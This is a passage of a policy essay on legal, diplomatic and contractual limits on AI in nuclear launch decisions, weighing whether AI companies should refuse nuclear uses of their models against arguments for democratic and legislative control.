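People often cite the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) as the American rule that keeps humans in charge of weapons. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, and it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

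A more basic limitation for nuclear launch is that the directive governs only weapon systems. A model that assesses a warning or drafts strike options in a headquarters is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover tasks 2 to 4 of the launch sequence. It would apply mainly to task 7, for instance if the Pentagon wanted the autonomous delivery systems that Vaddi imagines.

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it. In a June memorandum, Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days, by early September 2026. The 2023 version remains in force until a new one takes effect. Officials can also waive parts of the review process. Congress did not forbid such waivers in the fiscal 2026 defence act, but section 1061, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the secretary of defence to notify Congress of them.

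Besides these written rules, the Pentagon has given public assurances. Parnell's statement of February 2026 covered only autonomous weapons. In March, according to a report carried by Newswav, the Pentagon insisted that it already complied with the limits in a new Senate bill, including a nuclear ban. If that is right, the ban would require no change from the Pentagon today, and the argument for passing it is that it would bind later administrations.

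The "human in the loop" standard may also be changing in the Pentagon's own planning. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision of the doctrine on choosing targets. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", which is the weaker on-the-loop arrangement. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if the official meant current practice and the revision concerns future systems. The report does not connect the doctrine to nuclear weapons.

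### Bills that would go further

Members of Congress have tried since 2023 to write a firmer rule. That year, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck (the only Republican among them) introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which never became law, would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapons system outside meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch. A spending ban binds federal officials more than a statement of policy does, because they break the law if they spend money that Congress has withheld.

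Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March 2026. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The secretary of defence could waive the bill's separate limit on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nuclear ban.

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office justifies the ban on the grounds that some command decisions are too risky and consequential for machines to make, whatever the merits of AI-enabled decision-making. This supports a permanent limit, unlike Amodei's argument that autonomous weapons are not yet reliable enough. The bill's wording does not quite match this rationale, because "execution" most naturally means carrying out a launch, which is task 7 and perhaps task 6. On a strict reading, the Pentagon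 could let a model decide to strike as long as people carried out the launch. Slotkin plainly did not intend that, and press reports described the bill as a ban on AI-based decisions to launch, but the text of a statute carries more legal weight than its author's summary.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June 2026, avoids this gap. Liang reports that it would categorically prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Republican majority accepted this language, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also describes the provision as a ban on using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

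Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would have covered decision support by banning AI for the targeting of nuclear weapons, which belongs to task 4 (options). The committee did not take it up. The omission suggests that the committee's ban does not cover task 4, since Gillibrand saw a need for separate language. But Liang gives no reason for the omission, and the committee may simply have preferred the Reed and Coons text.

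None of this is law. The House narrowly passed a less detailed version in July, which tells the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves it more discretion. Senate Democrats blocked their own chamber's bill the same month in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, and it had not advanced by the autumn. As of 17 November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected this to happen together with the defence spending bill. If the chambers do not pass a common text before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers, the bills lapse and their sponsors have to start again.

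Even an enacted ban would work only if the executive obeyed it. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has denied that Congress had the authority to limit its power through some recent defence provisions, and has refused outright to follow others. Congress can respond by withholding money, holding hearings or impeaching officials. These measures are slow, so they could deter the Pentagon from building a forbidden system but could not stop its use in a crisis.

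### What Britain, France and the Seoul summit added

In a 2022 working paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, France, Britain and the United States jointly committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament, quotes this wording and observes that efforts to govern nuclear AI still centre on keeping a human in the loop.

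Britain has also pledged on its own, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The British government thus openly expected to use AI somewhere in those systems. "Political control" emphasises the prime minister's authority, and it is a weaker guarantee than the joint paper's of a role for people lower down, such as an officer assessing a warning.

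The United States had mixed success in persuading other governments to endorse human control over nuclear launch decisions. It included the commitment in a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the revised version that dozens of states joined that November. The commitment returned in the Blueprint for Action at the September 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. About 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States. China attended but did not endorse it, and Russia did not participate. States without nuclear weapons were expressing an opinion when they endorsed the commitment, since they have no launch decisions to keep under human control.

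Support had shrunk by the next summit in the series, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Roughly 35 of the 85 governments attending signed the closing document. The United States joined China in declining to sign.

### China, Russia and the United Nations

Two months after the Seoul summit, China did agree to a shorter statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the two countries' leaders had said so jointly. They did not define the statement's terms or set up a way to verify it.

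The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention informing or executing that decision, so each side could fully automate its warning assessment and still claim to comply. That may be why China could accept it after declining the Seoul Blueprint, though the Blueprint covered much else that Beijing might have disliked. The Lima statement overlaps only in part with section 1638, which calls for human action when crews carry out a president's decision, while the two leaders spoke about who makes it. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the two as the same policy.

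The Lima statement does not legally bind a new US administration, and talks between the US and Chinese governments have since moved to broader subjects. After Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, Axios reported an agreement on a "super intelligence" dialogue, and the American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither is known to have produced a commitment on nuclear use. An incident channel could still help in a nuclear crisis, for example by letting one side explain that an AI system had acted without orders, but only if both governments were willing to use it for military systems.

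Russia has made no public pledge comparable to the American, British and French one, though an American official publicly urged both Russia and China in May 2024 to match it. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. On paper, that rules out giving a machine independent authority to launch, but the doctrine does not specifically address AI. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI.

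A year later the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution specifically about the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to publish policies to that effect. Nearly 120 states voted in favour, but most nuclear-armed states did not, and the United States and Russia voted against. The American framework's ban was still in force, so the United States was opposing a request that resembled its own policy.

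### How the government rules compare with company limits

The table covers the main government texts and the company terms. For a political statement, "in force" means only that the governments that issued it have not publicly withdrawn it.

| Rule and status | Who has to follow it | What it bars | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review, 2022; one administration's policy | The Pentagon | Leaving humans out of critical actions that inform or execute the president's decision | The president and the Pentagon | Any administration |
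| White House framework, October 2024; rescinded June 2026 | National security agencies | The same, and unlabelled intelligence reports based solely on AI | The White House and agency heads | The president, who did |
| Section 1638, December 2024; in force | The US government, as a policy | AI that compromises nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out an order | No specific body; Congress through oversight | Congress |
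| Directive 3000.09, 2023; in force until replaced | The Pentagon | Weapons that do not allow appropriate human judgement | Pentagon reviewers, with waivers possible | The Pentagon |
| Slotkin's bill, March 2026; not enacted | The Pentagon | AI in executing a nuclear launch | Congress, mainly through funding and oversight | Congress |
| Senate committee's ban, June 2026; not enacted | The Pentagon | AI for the decision to launch | Congress, as above | Congress |
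| French, British and US pledge, 2022; in force | The three governments | Leaving humans out of critical informing or executing actions | Nobody | Each government for itself |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024; in force | The US and China, politically | Giving up human control of the decision | Nobody | Either government |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024; in force | Endorsing states, politically | The same as the three-power pledge | Nobody | Each state for itself |
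| OpenAI's contract clause, February 2026 | The Pentagon | A model taking over a decision that the rules reserve for a human | OpenAI, by ending the contract | Both parties; the government indirectly, by changing the rules |
| Google's reported contract, April 2026 | The Pentagon | Possibly nothing: autonomous weapons "should not" lack human oversight | Doubtful, since Google has no veto | Both parties |
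| Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, February 2026 | Anthropic, in the contracts it accepts | Weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely | Anthropic, by refusing a contract | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | Customers without special terms | Operating nuclear weapons or planning their deployment | Anthropic, by cutting off access | Anthropic |

Nearly all of these rules limit delegation by barring a machine from making the launch decision or acting on it alone. The wording that includes "informing" goes further because it also keeps a person involved in assessing a warning. But it doesn't limit how much of that person's information comes from a model, guarantee them time to question that information, or require a second source to confirm it. A government could therefore comply fully even if the officer involved approves every model output.

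The use of AI in the four-day crisis described earlier would be allowed under all the government rules now in force, because humans took part in informing the decision as well as making it. Two rules might have changed what happened. Gillibrand's ban could have kept the model from drafting the options, but the committee left it out of its bill. The White House rescinded the framework's labelling rule, under which the president could have learned that the 80 per cent estimate came from a machine.

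## The case for AI companies refusing nuclear launch uses

Most government rules don't stop AI from shaping the information behind a launch decision, so several arms control specialists and institutes have asked AI developers to take on duties themselves. Their main proposals call for testing, openness and help with oversight, but not for refusing nuclear customers. The argument for refusal combines points from several documents, and some of their authors would reject the conclusion.

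### What the Asilomar Principles ask of developers

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in Monterey, California, brought together more than 100 people from governments, universities, US national laboratories and AI companies. They met at Asilomar, the conference ground where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the organisers deliberately invoked that tradition of scientists governing their own work.

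The meeting led to seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published on 18 June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The five authors, all connected to the center, drew on the participants' discussions but adopted the text themselves, as the conference's secretariat. The text lists no signatories, so it doesn't commit the participants or their employers.

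The second principle states that AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". Leaders must be able to override a system's outputs even under severe time pressure, and civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any AI used in nuclear decision support. New sensors and NC3 systems should enter service only if someone has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. These demands on decision support go well beyond current government rules, but only states could meet most of them, because states run the systems.

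The fourth principle applies directly to developers and is less demanding. Under it, developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make nuclear use or proliferation easier, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. A company could do all of this and still sell Strategic Command a model for drafting strike options.

No company is known to have signed the principles. Shaw and colleagues report that "several leading AI companies", which they do not name, have endorsed the need for an ongoing Asilomar process. That is support for further meetings, the next of which is due in April 2027. Richard Johnson of OpenAI, a former Pentagon official, and Paige Kunkle of Google DeepMind spoke at the first meeting, according to its programme, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026). The questions listed for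 Johnson's panel included the potential of industry self-regulation, but speaking on a panel doesn't commit an employer to anything.

### Other requests to the industry

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, address AI researchers rather than companies. They want researchers to build the tools a future treaty would need, such as ways for several countries to inspect a military model or monitor the computing power behind it. They do not ask anyone to withhold a model from nuclear work.

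Nuclear policy institutes have mostly asked for closer cooperation. One of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's two recommendations (2025) is to create incentives for the private sector to engage in nuclear security innovation. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) says developers have a duty to be transparent, give access for testing, and build systems that people can monitor and halt. It places the main responsibility for nuclear operations on states, because they control the arsenals, doctrine and command systems. The Rome Declaration itself, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), asks developers, among others, for restraint, but it seeks a treaty on AI in launch systems.

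The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, an industry programme, brings member firms together to agree on threat models, tests and safeguards for "dual-use nuclear applications". The programme addresses the older worry about misuse of nuclear knowledge and materials, but the forum would also be an obvious place to draft a common promise about AI in launch decisions.

Some members of Congress have come closer to endorsing limits set by vendors. In March 2026 six Democratic senators wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft about their work with the Pentagon. In the letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026), they argued that Congress is ultimately responsible for binding rules, but that companies may reasonably attach safeguards to powerful products in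 the meantime. They asked about autonomous weapons and surveillance but not about nuclear weapons. This is surprising, since three of the signers, Slotkin, Gillibrand and Coons, sponsored bills on military AI that year.

### What developers know about their models

One reason for developers to set limits is that they know best where their models fail. They train and test the models and see the errors that many customers encounter. Herzog and colleagues argue that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. Amodei relied on this kind of knowledge when he judged current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

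But a company that knows its model well may still not know how it will perform in a nuclear crisis. Shaw and colleagues think the danger depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions it may influence. The Pentagon knows these things, but a company whose model runs on a classified network may not. Developers also don't understand large parts of how their own models behave. Fujimoto and Benz write that nobody yet has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

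Supporters of refusal can answer that this ignorance strengthens their case. If neither the company nor the customer can establish how a model behaves in a nuclear crisis, the company has good reason not to sell it for that use. This argument is persuasive for now, but the limit it supports would lose its justification as testing improved. The Pentagon could also run its own tests on data that the company never sees.

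Reliability matters most for decision support, where people disagree about whether AI would help. A permanent ban on letting a model decide to launch a nuclear strike needs a different justification, such as the one Slotkin's office gave for her bill.

### Government policy can change

A second premise is that a government's promise may not outlast the administration that made it. The best evidence is the rescission of the American nuclear ban in June 2026. International diplomacy has not produced a substitute. According to Shaw and colleagues, negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every reference to AI from the draft final document, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

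Companies can change their policies even more easily than governments can, because they don't need a vote or a new leader. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, calls changeable national policies and executive orders inadequate and asks for legislation and international agreements. He thinks the men who run AI companies have a moral responsibility to help but "cannot be counted on" to do so.

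A supporter of company limits can accept all of that and still want a company promise until the legislation passes, which is roughly the senators' position. Even if both can be changed, two safeguards are better than one if they are unlikely to be removed at the same time. A contract term is also harder to drop than a usage policy.

The two barriers are not fully independent, though. An administration that wanted to relax its own rule would probably press its suppliers to relax theirs, and the June memorandum already gives agencies grounds to do so. A company promise would therefore protect better against neglect, such as a later administration forgetting to replace the old rule, than against a government determined to remove the limit.

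### How much a promise would cost

Nuclear states already say that humans will keep control of launch decisions, so a company that says the same would seem to give up little business. Recent statements support the first part of this argument. In its report to the 2026 review conference, quoted by Kimball, the US promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia, which had made no comparable pledge before, reported in May 2026 that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces and called this approach an "immutable constant". The Pentagon had claimed in March that it already complied with the nuclear ban in Slotkin's bill.

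Nobody has announced a plan to let a model choose whether to strike, so a company that promises to refuse that use gives up no sales, and the promise may change nothing. The company would lose sales if it also refused decision support. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's mission because it helped to analyse vast streams of data.

Even a redundant promise can lose a company business if the customer objects to vendors setting limits at all. The Pentagon denied any interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Yet after Anthropic insisted on limits that included such weapons, the government designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from defence contracts.

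The best reply is that a company can refuse a use more easily before anyone depends on it. Shaw and colleagues warn that the room for restraint narrows considerably once nuclear planners have adopted a capability. On this view, a promise about the launch decision is worth making while that use still looks remote. This is a fair defence of a narrow promise, as long as the company doesn't present it as a solution to bad advice from AI.

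### Matching promises by rivals

If the Pentagon needs at least one of the AI companies that supply it, matching promises to refuse nuclear uses would remove the commercial penalty for refusing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Pentagon pays two equally capable suppliers $100 million each. If only one refuses, it may lose its contract to the other. If both refuse, the Pentagon has to accept the limit, and both keep their contracts.

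A shared refusal seemed possible during Anthropic's dispute. Futurism, citing Axios, reported a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he would draw the same line as Anthropic, including keeping humans in the loop for high-stakes automated decisions. Two coalitions of workers, with members at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, demanded that their employers join Anthropic in refusing unrestricted military use.

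The resulting contracts differed. OpenAI's clause depends on existing rules, and Google's reported terms may not be binding. Although the companies made similar public statements, they did not secure a common minimum that the Pentagon had to accept.

A third supplier that accepts every lawful use would also break the arrangement in the example, and so would an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's permission. Competitors who agree on what they will refuse to sell may also face antitrust questions. Supporters can reply that it would still help if a few companies separately made the same promise, because the Pentagon would lose some of its best options and each company would look less eccentric. This would reduce the penalty for refusing but not remove it. The size of the penalty would depend on how much better the refusing companies' models were than the rest.

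### What a usable clause must specify

A usable contract clause has to name the tasks it bars. The Asilomar wording, "otherwise cause", is too vague, because a mistaken warning can help cause a launch even if a president makes the decision. Kimball's more specific proposal would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority, and would bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones during a nuclear conflict.

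Decision support is the hardest use to write rules for. A company could allow it, ban it or attach conditions. The European Leadership Network commentary proposes three minimum conditions: leaders know which assessments came from AI, can challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the time and authority to disregard them. A company's rules can require AI assessments to be labeled, but they can't give leaders more time to decide in a 15-minute attack.

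A refusal can also protect the independence of the Pentagon's two warning sources. Suppose satellites and radar each give a false alarm in one case in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would then be wrong in about one case in a million. If a single model interprets both and makes the same mistake on both in one case in 10,000, a false alarm that appears to have two sources becomes about 100 times more likely. These rates are invented, but the risk of a shared mistake is why a clause might require a source that no AI model has interpreted.

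Conditions limited to nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) would miss the indirect route that worries Shanahan, in which AI-generated intelligence summaries reach a nuclear briefing. The company cannot know in advance which summaries will end up there, so a workable clause would apply the conditions when staff bring the material into the briefing. The company would then have to rely on the customer to comply.

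The missile defence exception also needs a limit. It could cover only interceptors fired at missiles already in flight and omit Anthropic's undefined "similar uses". If the same model's assessment also goes to the president's advisers, the rules on decision support should apply to it.

The Pentagon often buys AI as part of another company's product. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. A clause refusing nuclear launch uses must therefore bind contractors and cloud providers, and require them to pass it on to their customers.

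Finally, the clause must specify who can amend it. Requiring both parties' consent prevents either from changing it alone, but they could still agree to change it quietly. Public notice would help prevent this, as would a right to tell Congress. The senators had such a right in mind when they asked companies whether their contracts restricted these disclosures.

### A narrow clause and a broad one

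The two clauses below are illustrations, and no company or government has proposed them. The narrow one covers the launch decision itself:

> The customer will not use the model to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to make the final choice of a strike option, to produce a launch order that the person with launch authority has not given, or to release a nuclear weapon at a target no human has approved. The customer may use the model to inform human decisions and to fire interceptors at missiles already in flight. These limits apply whatever the law permits. Anyone who supplies the model to the customer, or receives it from the customer, must accept the same terms. Any change needs both parties' written consent and 90 days' public notice.

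The broad one keeps those terms and adds limits on advice:

> The customer will not use the model to select nuclear targets, to draft, adapt or rank nuclear strike options, or to plan or carry out attacks on another state's nuclear forces. The customer may use the model to detect or assess a nuclear attack, or to brief leaders in a nuclear crisis, if the briefing identifies the model's work and auditors can examine the inputs and outputs. An officer must judge every warning, using at least one source that no AI model has interpreted. The same conditions apply when staff include the model's earlier work in a nuclear briefing.

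| Use of the model | Would the narrow clause stop it? | Would the broad clause stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting missiles or assessing a warning (tasks 1 and 2) | No | No, but the conditions apply |
| Replacing an officer in Petrov's position | No | Yes |
| Briefing the president (task 3) | No | No, but the conditions apply |
| Drafting or ranking strike options (task 4) | No | Yes |
| Choosing to strike (task 5) | Yes, even if the law changes | Yes, even if the law changes |
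| Sending an order that the president gave (task 6) | No | No |
| Choosing nuclear targets after the president approves a broad option (task 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Firing interceptors at incoming missiles | No | No |
| Planning a conventional attack on an enemy's nuclear missiles | No | Yes |

The narrow clause would change nothing in the four-day crisis described earlier. The broad clause would require planners to write the three options themselves, and the president would learn that the 80 per cent estimate came from a model. The president could still act on that estimate, even if it was wrong.

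The broad clause also has a safety drawback. If AI could speed up the drafting of new strike options, a president might have a smaller option than those in the black book. Without that option, the president might choose a larger strike than the situation called for, or not strike at all. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, argues that better detection could strengthen deterrence if the Pentagon manages hazards such as automation bias. The broad clause allows AI in detection, but its requirement for a source untouched by AI could delay a warning when minutes matter.

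The Pentagon could accept most of the narrow clause without changing its stated policy. The sentence it would be most likely to reject is "These limits apply whatever the law permits", because it conflicts with the Pentagon's demand to use AI for all lawful purposes. Without that sentence, the clause would offer little more protection than OpenAI's existing one if a later government changed the rules.

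## The case against relying on company limits

A contract clause that applies regardless of what the law permits puts a company's judgement above the government's for at least one use of its product. Pentagon officials and some independent scholars object to that in principle, because nobody elected the company. Arms control campaigners think a company's promise is too weak, and want governments to bind themselves by law or treaty. Other critics doubt that any leader would let a machine choose to launch, or think the real danger comes before the launch decision, from bad warnings, AI-assisted targeting and lack of time.

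### The democratic argument

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, argued during the dispute with Anthropic that it is undemocratic for a company to limit military use of AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports his reasoning that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. He rejected the idea that a single company could add its own rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He also thought a company should not sell AI to a defence department and then forbid its use for ordinary defence work. He did want safeguards, but ones tuned for the military.

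Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that the Pentagon answers to an elected president, while Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public". Voters who dislike a president's nuclear policy can elect someone else, but they can't replace a company's board.

The most careful version of this case comes from Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who distrusts the current administration. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, he argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. He also tests the principle on a hypothetical case with different politics, in which a future president depends on xAI's models and xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who cheered Anthropic's limits would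 probably want that president to be free of xAI's. Rozenshtein still thinks a company may refuse work it objects to, as long as it accepts that the government may then buy elsewhere.

Officials add that a vendor cannot foresee what a war will require. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader in January 2026, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether the raid had used Claude. Anthropic called this a routine question. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael took it as a warning and wondered what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened" in the next operation. Claude was then the only model authorised for classified work, so the Pentagon had no alternative. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes a further argument from defence officials, that a vendor's conditions are unrealistic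 because military operations unfold in grey zones.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a meeting with Amodei that no company could dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). He later accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a statement reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

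These officials were mostly talking about conventional operations and surveillance. Their reasoning is arguably stronger for nuclear weapons, because NC3 must always work when the president orders a launch. If a planner asked a model to adapt a strike option and a classifier blocked the request because it mentioned nuclear weapons, the president could lose several of the seven minutes in Blair's timeline while staff found another way. The vendor would then have affected a lawful decision that only the president has the authority to make.

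### How well the democratic argument fits a launch limit

Defenders of company limits can reply that barring a model from choosing to strike takes no power from the president. It keeps the decision with the elected official, where the US government says it belongs. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation makes a comparable point about surveillance in Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. He writes that a company that refuses to support spying on Americans is "aligning itself with longstanding democratic guardrails". This reply works well for the narrow clause sketched earlier, but much less well for the broad one, which would stop planners from using a lawful tool to draft options that the president might want.

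The F-35 comparison also supports the companies a little. Aircraft manufacturers do not choose missions, but they publish limits on speed, load and manoeuvre, and an air force that ignores those limits knows it is taking a risk. A company that declares its model unfit to assess a nuclear warning is doing something similar. Critics can fairly answer that the dispute is entirely about contract terms that forbid a use, which go further than a manual's warning to the customer.

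Michael's worry about a sudden refusal is an argument against unexpected limits. If a contract excludes a use from the start, planners will not build procedures that depend on the model for it, so the model cannot fail them during a launch decision. According to Common Dreams, Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting military operations. That offer is hard to reconcile with the accusation that he wanted a veto, although switching providers during a war could still be slow and risky.

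The critics also disagree about how much power a vendor has. Hegseth described it as a veto. Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic's stance "can't actually constrain the government", because the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else. Who is right depends on whether the government has other suppliers. Hegseth had a point while Claude was the only model on the classified networks. Michael then set out to bring in several suppliers on identical terms, saying he needed redundancy. The more he succeeds, the less any one company's limit can block the government's use of AI or protect anyone from it.

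Congress is also part of elected government, and Rozenshtein and Castro both want legislators to settle the matter. Castro argues in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should do so. Amodei himself called for formal guardrails from Congress in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) goes further, proposing that the executive need congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Nuclear launch is an awkward case for all of them because the president has sole authority to order it. The "democratic process" at that moment consists of one person, and Congress can contribute only by making rules in advance.

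The podcaster Robert Wiblin argues that people may weigh the outcome of a decision as well as the process behind it, and that noticing a conflict between the two is not hypocrisy. A defender of company limits could therefore believe that Congress should decide and, until it does, still prefer a company's limit to no limit.

Michael objects to rules that go beyond what Congress has passed, so he would have little reason to oppose a clause that copied an enacted ban, such as the one in the Senate committee's bill. His practical worry would also weaken if limits agreed in advance went several years without interrupting an operation. Rozenshtein's argument depends on whether the Pentagon can find a substitute. If every capable supplier refused the same nuclear use and no open-weight model was good enough, he would have to drop the claim that company limits cannot constrain the government, but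 he might then object more strongly on democratic grounds.

### The demand for binding rules

Rozenshtein also argues that only legislation can survive a change of supplier or president. Many people with no sympathy for the Pentagon agree. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, admire Amodei's stance but call it "primarily posturing". They point out that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so it would have AI even if every large company refused to sell. They write that corporate barriers are neither permanent nor "particularly sturdy", and that if the public finds a military use unacceptable, it should pass a law against it.

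The broadest appeal for binding rules is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage. More than 200 prominent people launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 300 have now signed. They want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. All three signed as individuals, and none of their employers is listed as a signatory.

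Nuclear launch has a smaller place in this campaign than some supporters suggest. Connor Leahy writes in *Draw a red line against AI in nuclear war* that the letter seeks red lines against using AI for nuclear war, but the letter never mentions nuclear weapons. They appear in the campaign's answers to common questions, which give a ban on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI as one example of a possible red line. The organisers say the United States and China have already agreed on this principle, although the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the organisers' six workshops, participants kept returning to the same six risks, and nuclear command was not among them. The organisers endorse no specific red line, so the campaign could lead to a treaty without any rule on launch.

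In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues call for a formal, binding ban on AI systems that make nuclear launch decisions, "regardless of human oversight". This would outlaw even a system that picks a strike and waits for a person to press a button. They would also ban or tightly restrict AI advice on nuclear strategy. For validating other AI-enabled weapons, they prefer a standing forum, which would keep updating its standards, to a fixed treaty. They treat nuclear command as an exception because the stakes are so high and AI behaves too unpredictably under real conditions.

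The least binding of these proposals is the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. It came out of three years of talks among experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. Its main proposals are:

- a joint political declaration by the five governments that humans remain responsible for nuclear decisions, including the supporting systems
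- an air gap, meaning no electronic connection, between the launch command and any system for warning or decision support
- a second source to compare with any AI that detects threats
- a promise not to use AI to attack or deceive another state's nuclear command systems
- regular national audits, which each government would carry out voluntarily

The framework would eventually add an international agency to recommend standards. But a government can drop a political declaration or voluntary audits, much as a company can drop its promise. The framework belongs with the demand for binding rules mainly because it puts the duty on states.

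The Rome Declaration of July 2026 asks for a treaty. The physicians' group IPPNW and a standing assembly of laureates initiated the meeting that produced it, and the Vatican hosted the meeting at Castel Gandolfo, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that more than 200 people took part, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Jason Pruet sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems. The participants adopted the declaration collectively, without a list of names, so it does not commit the three companies.

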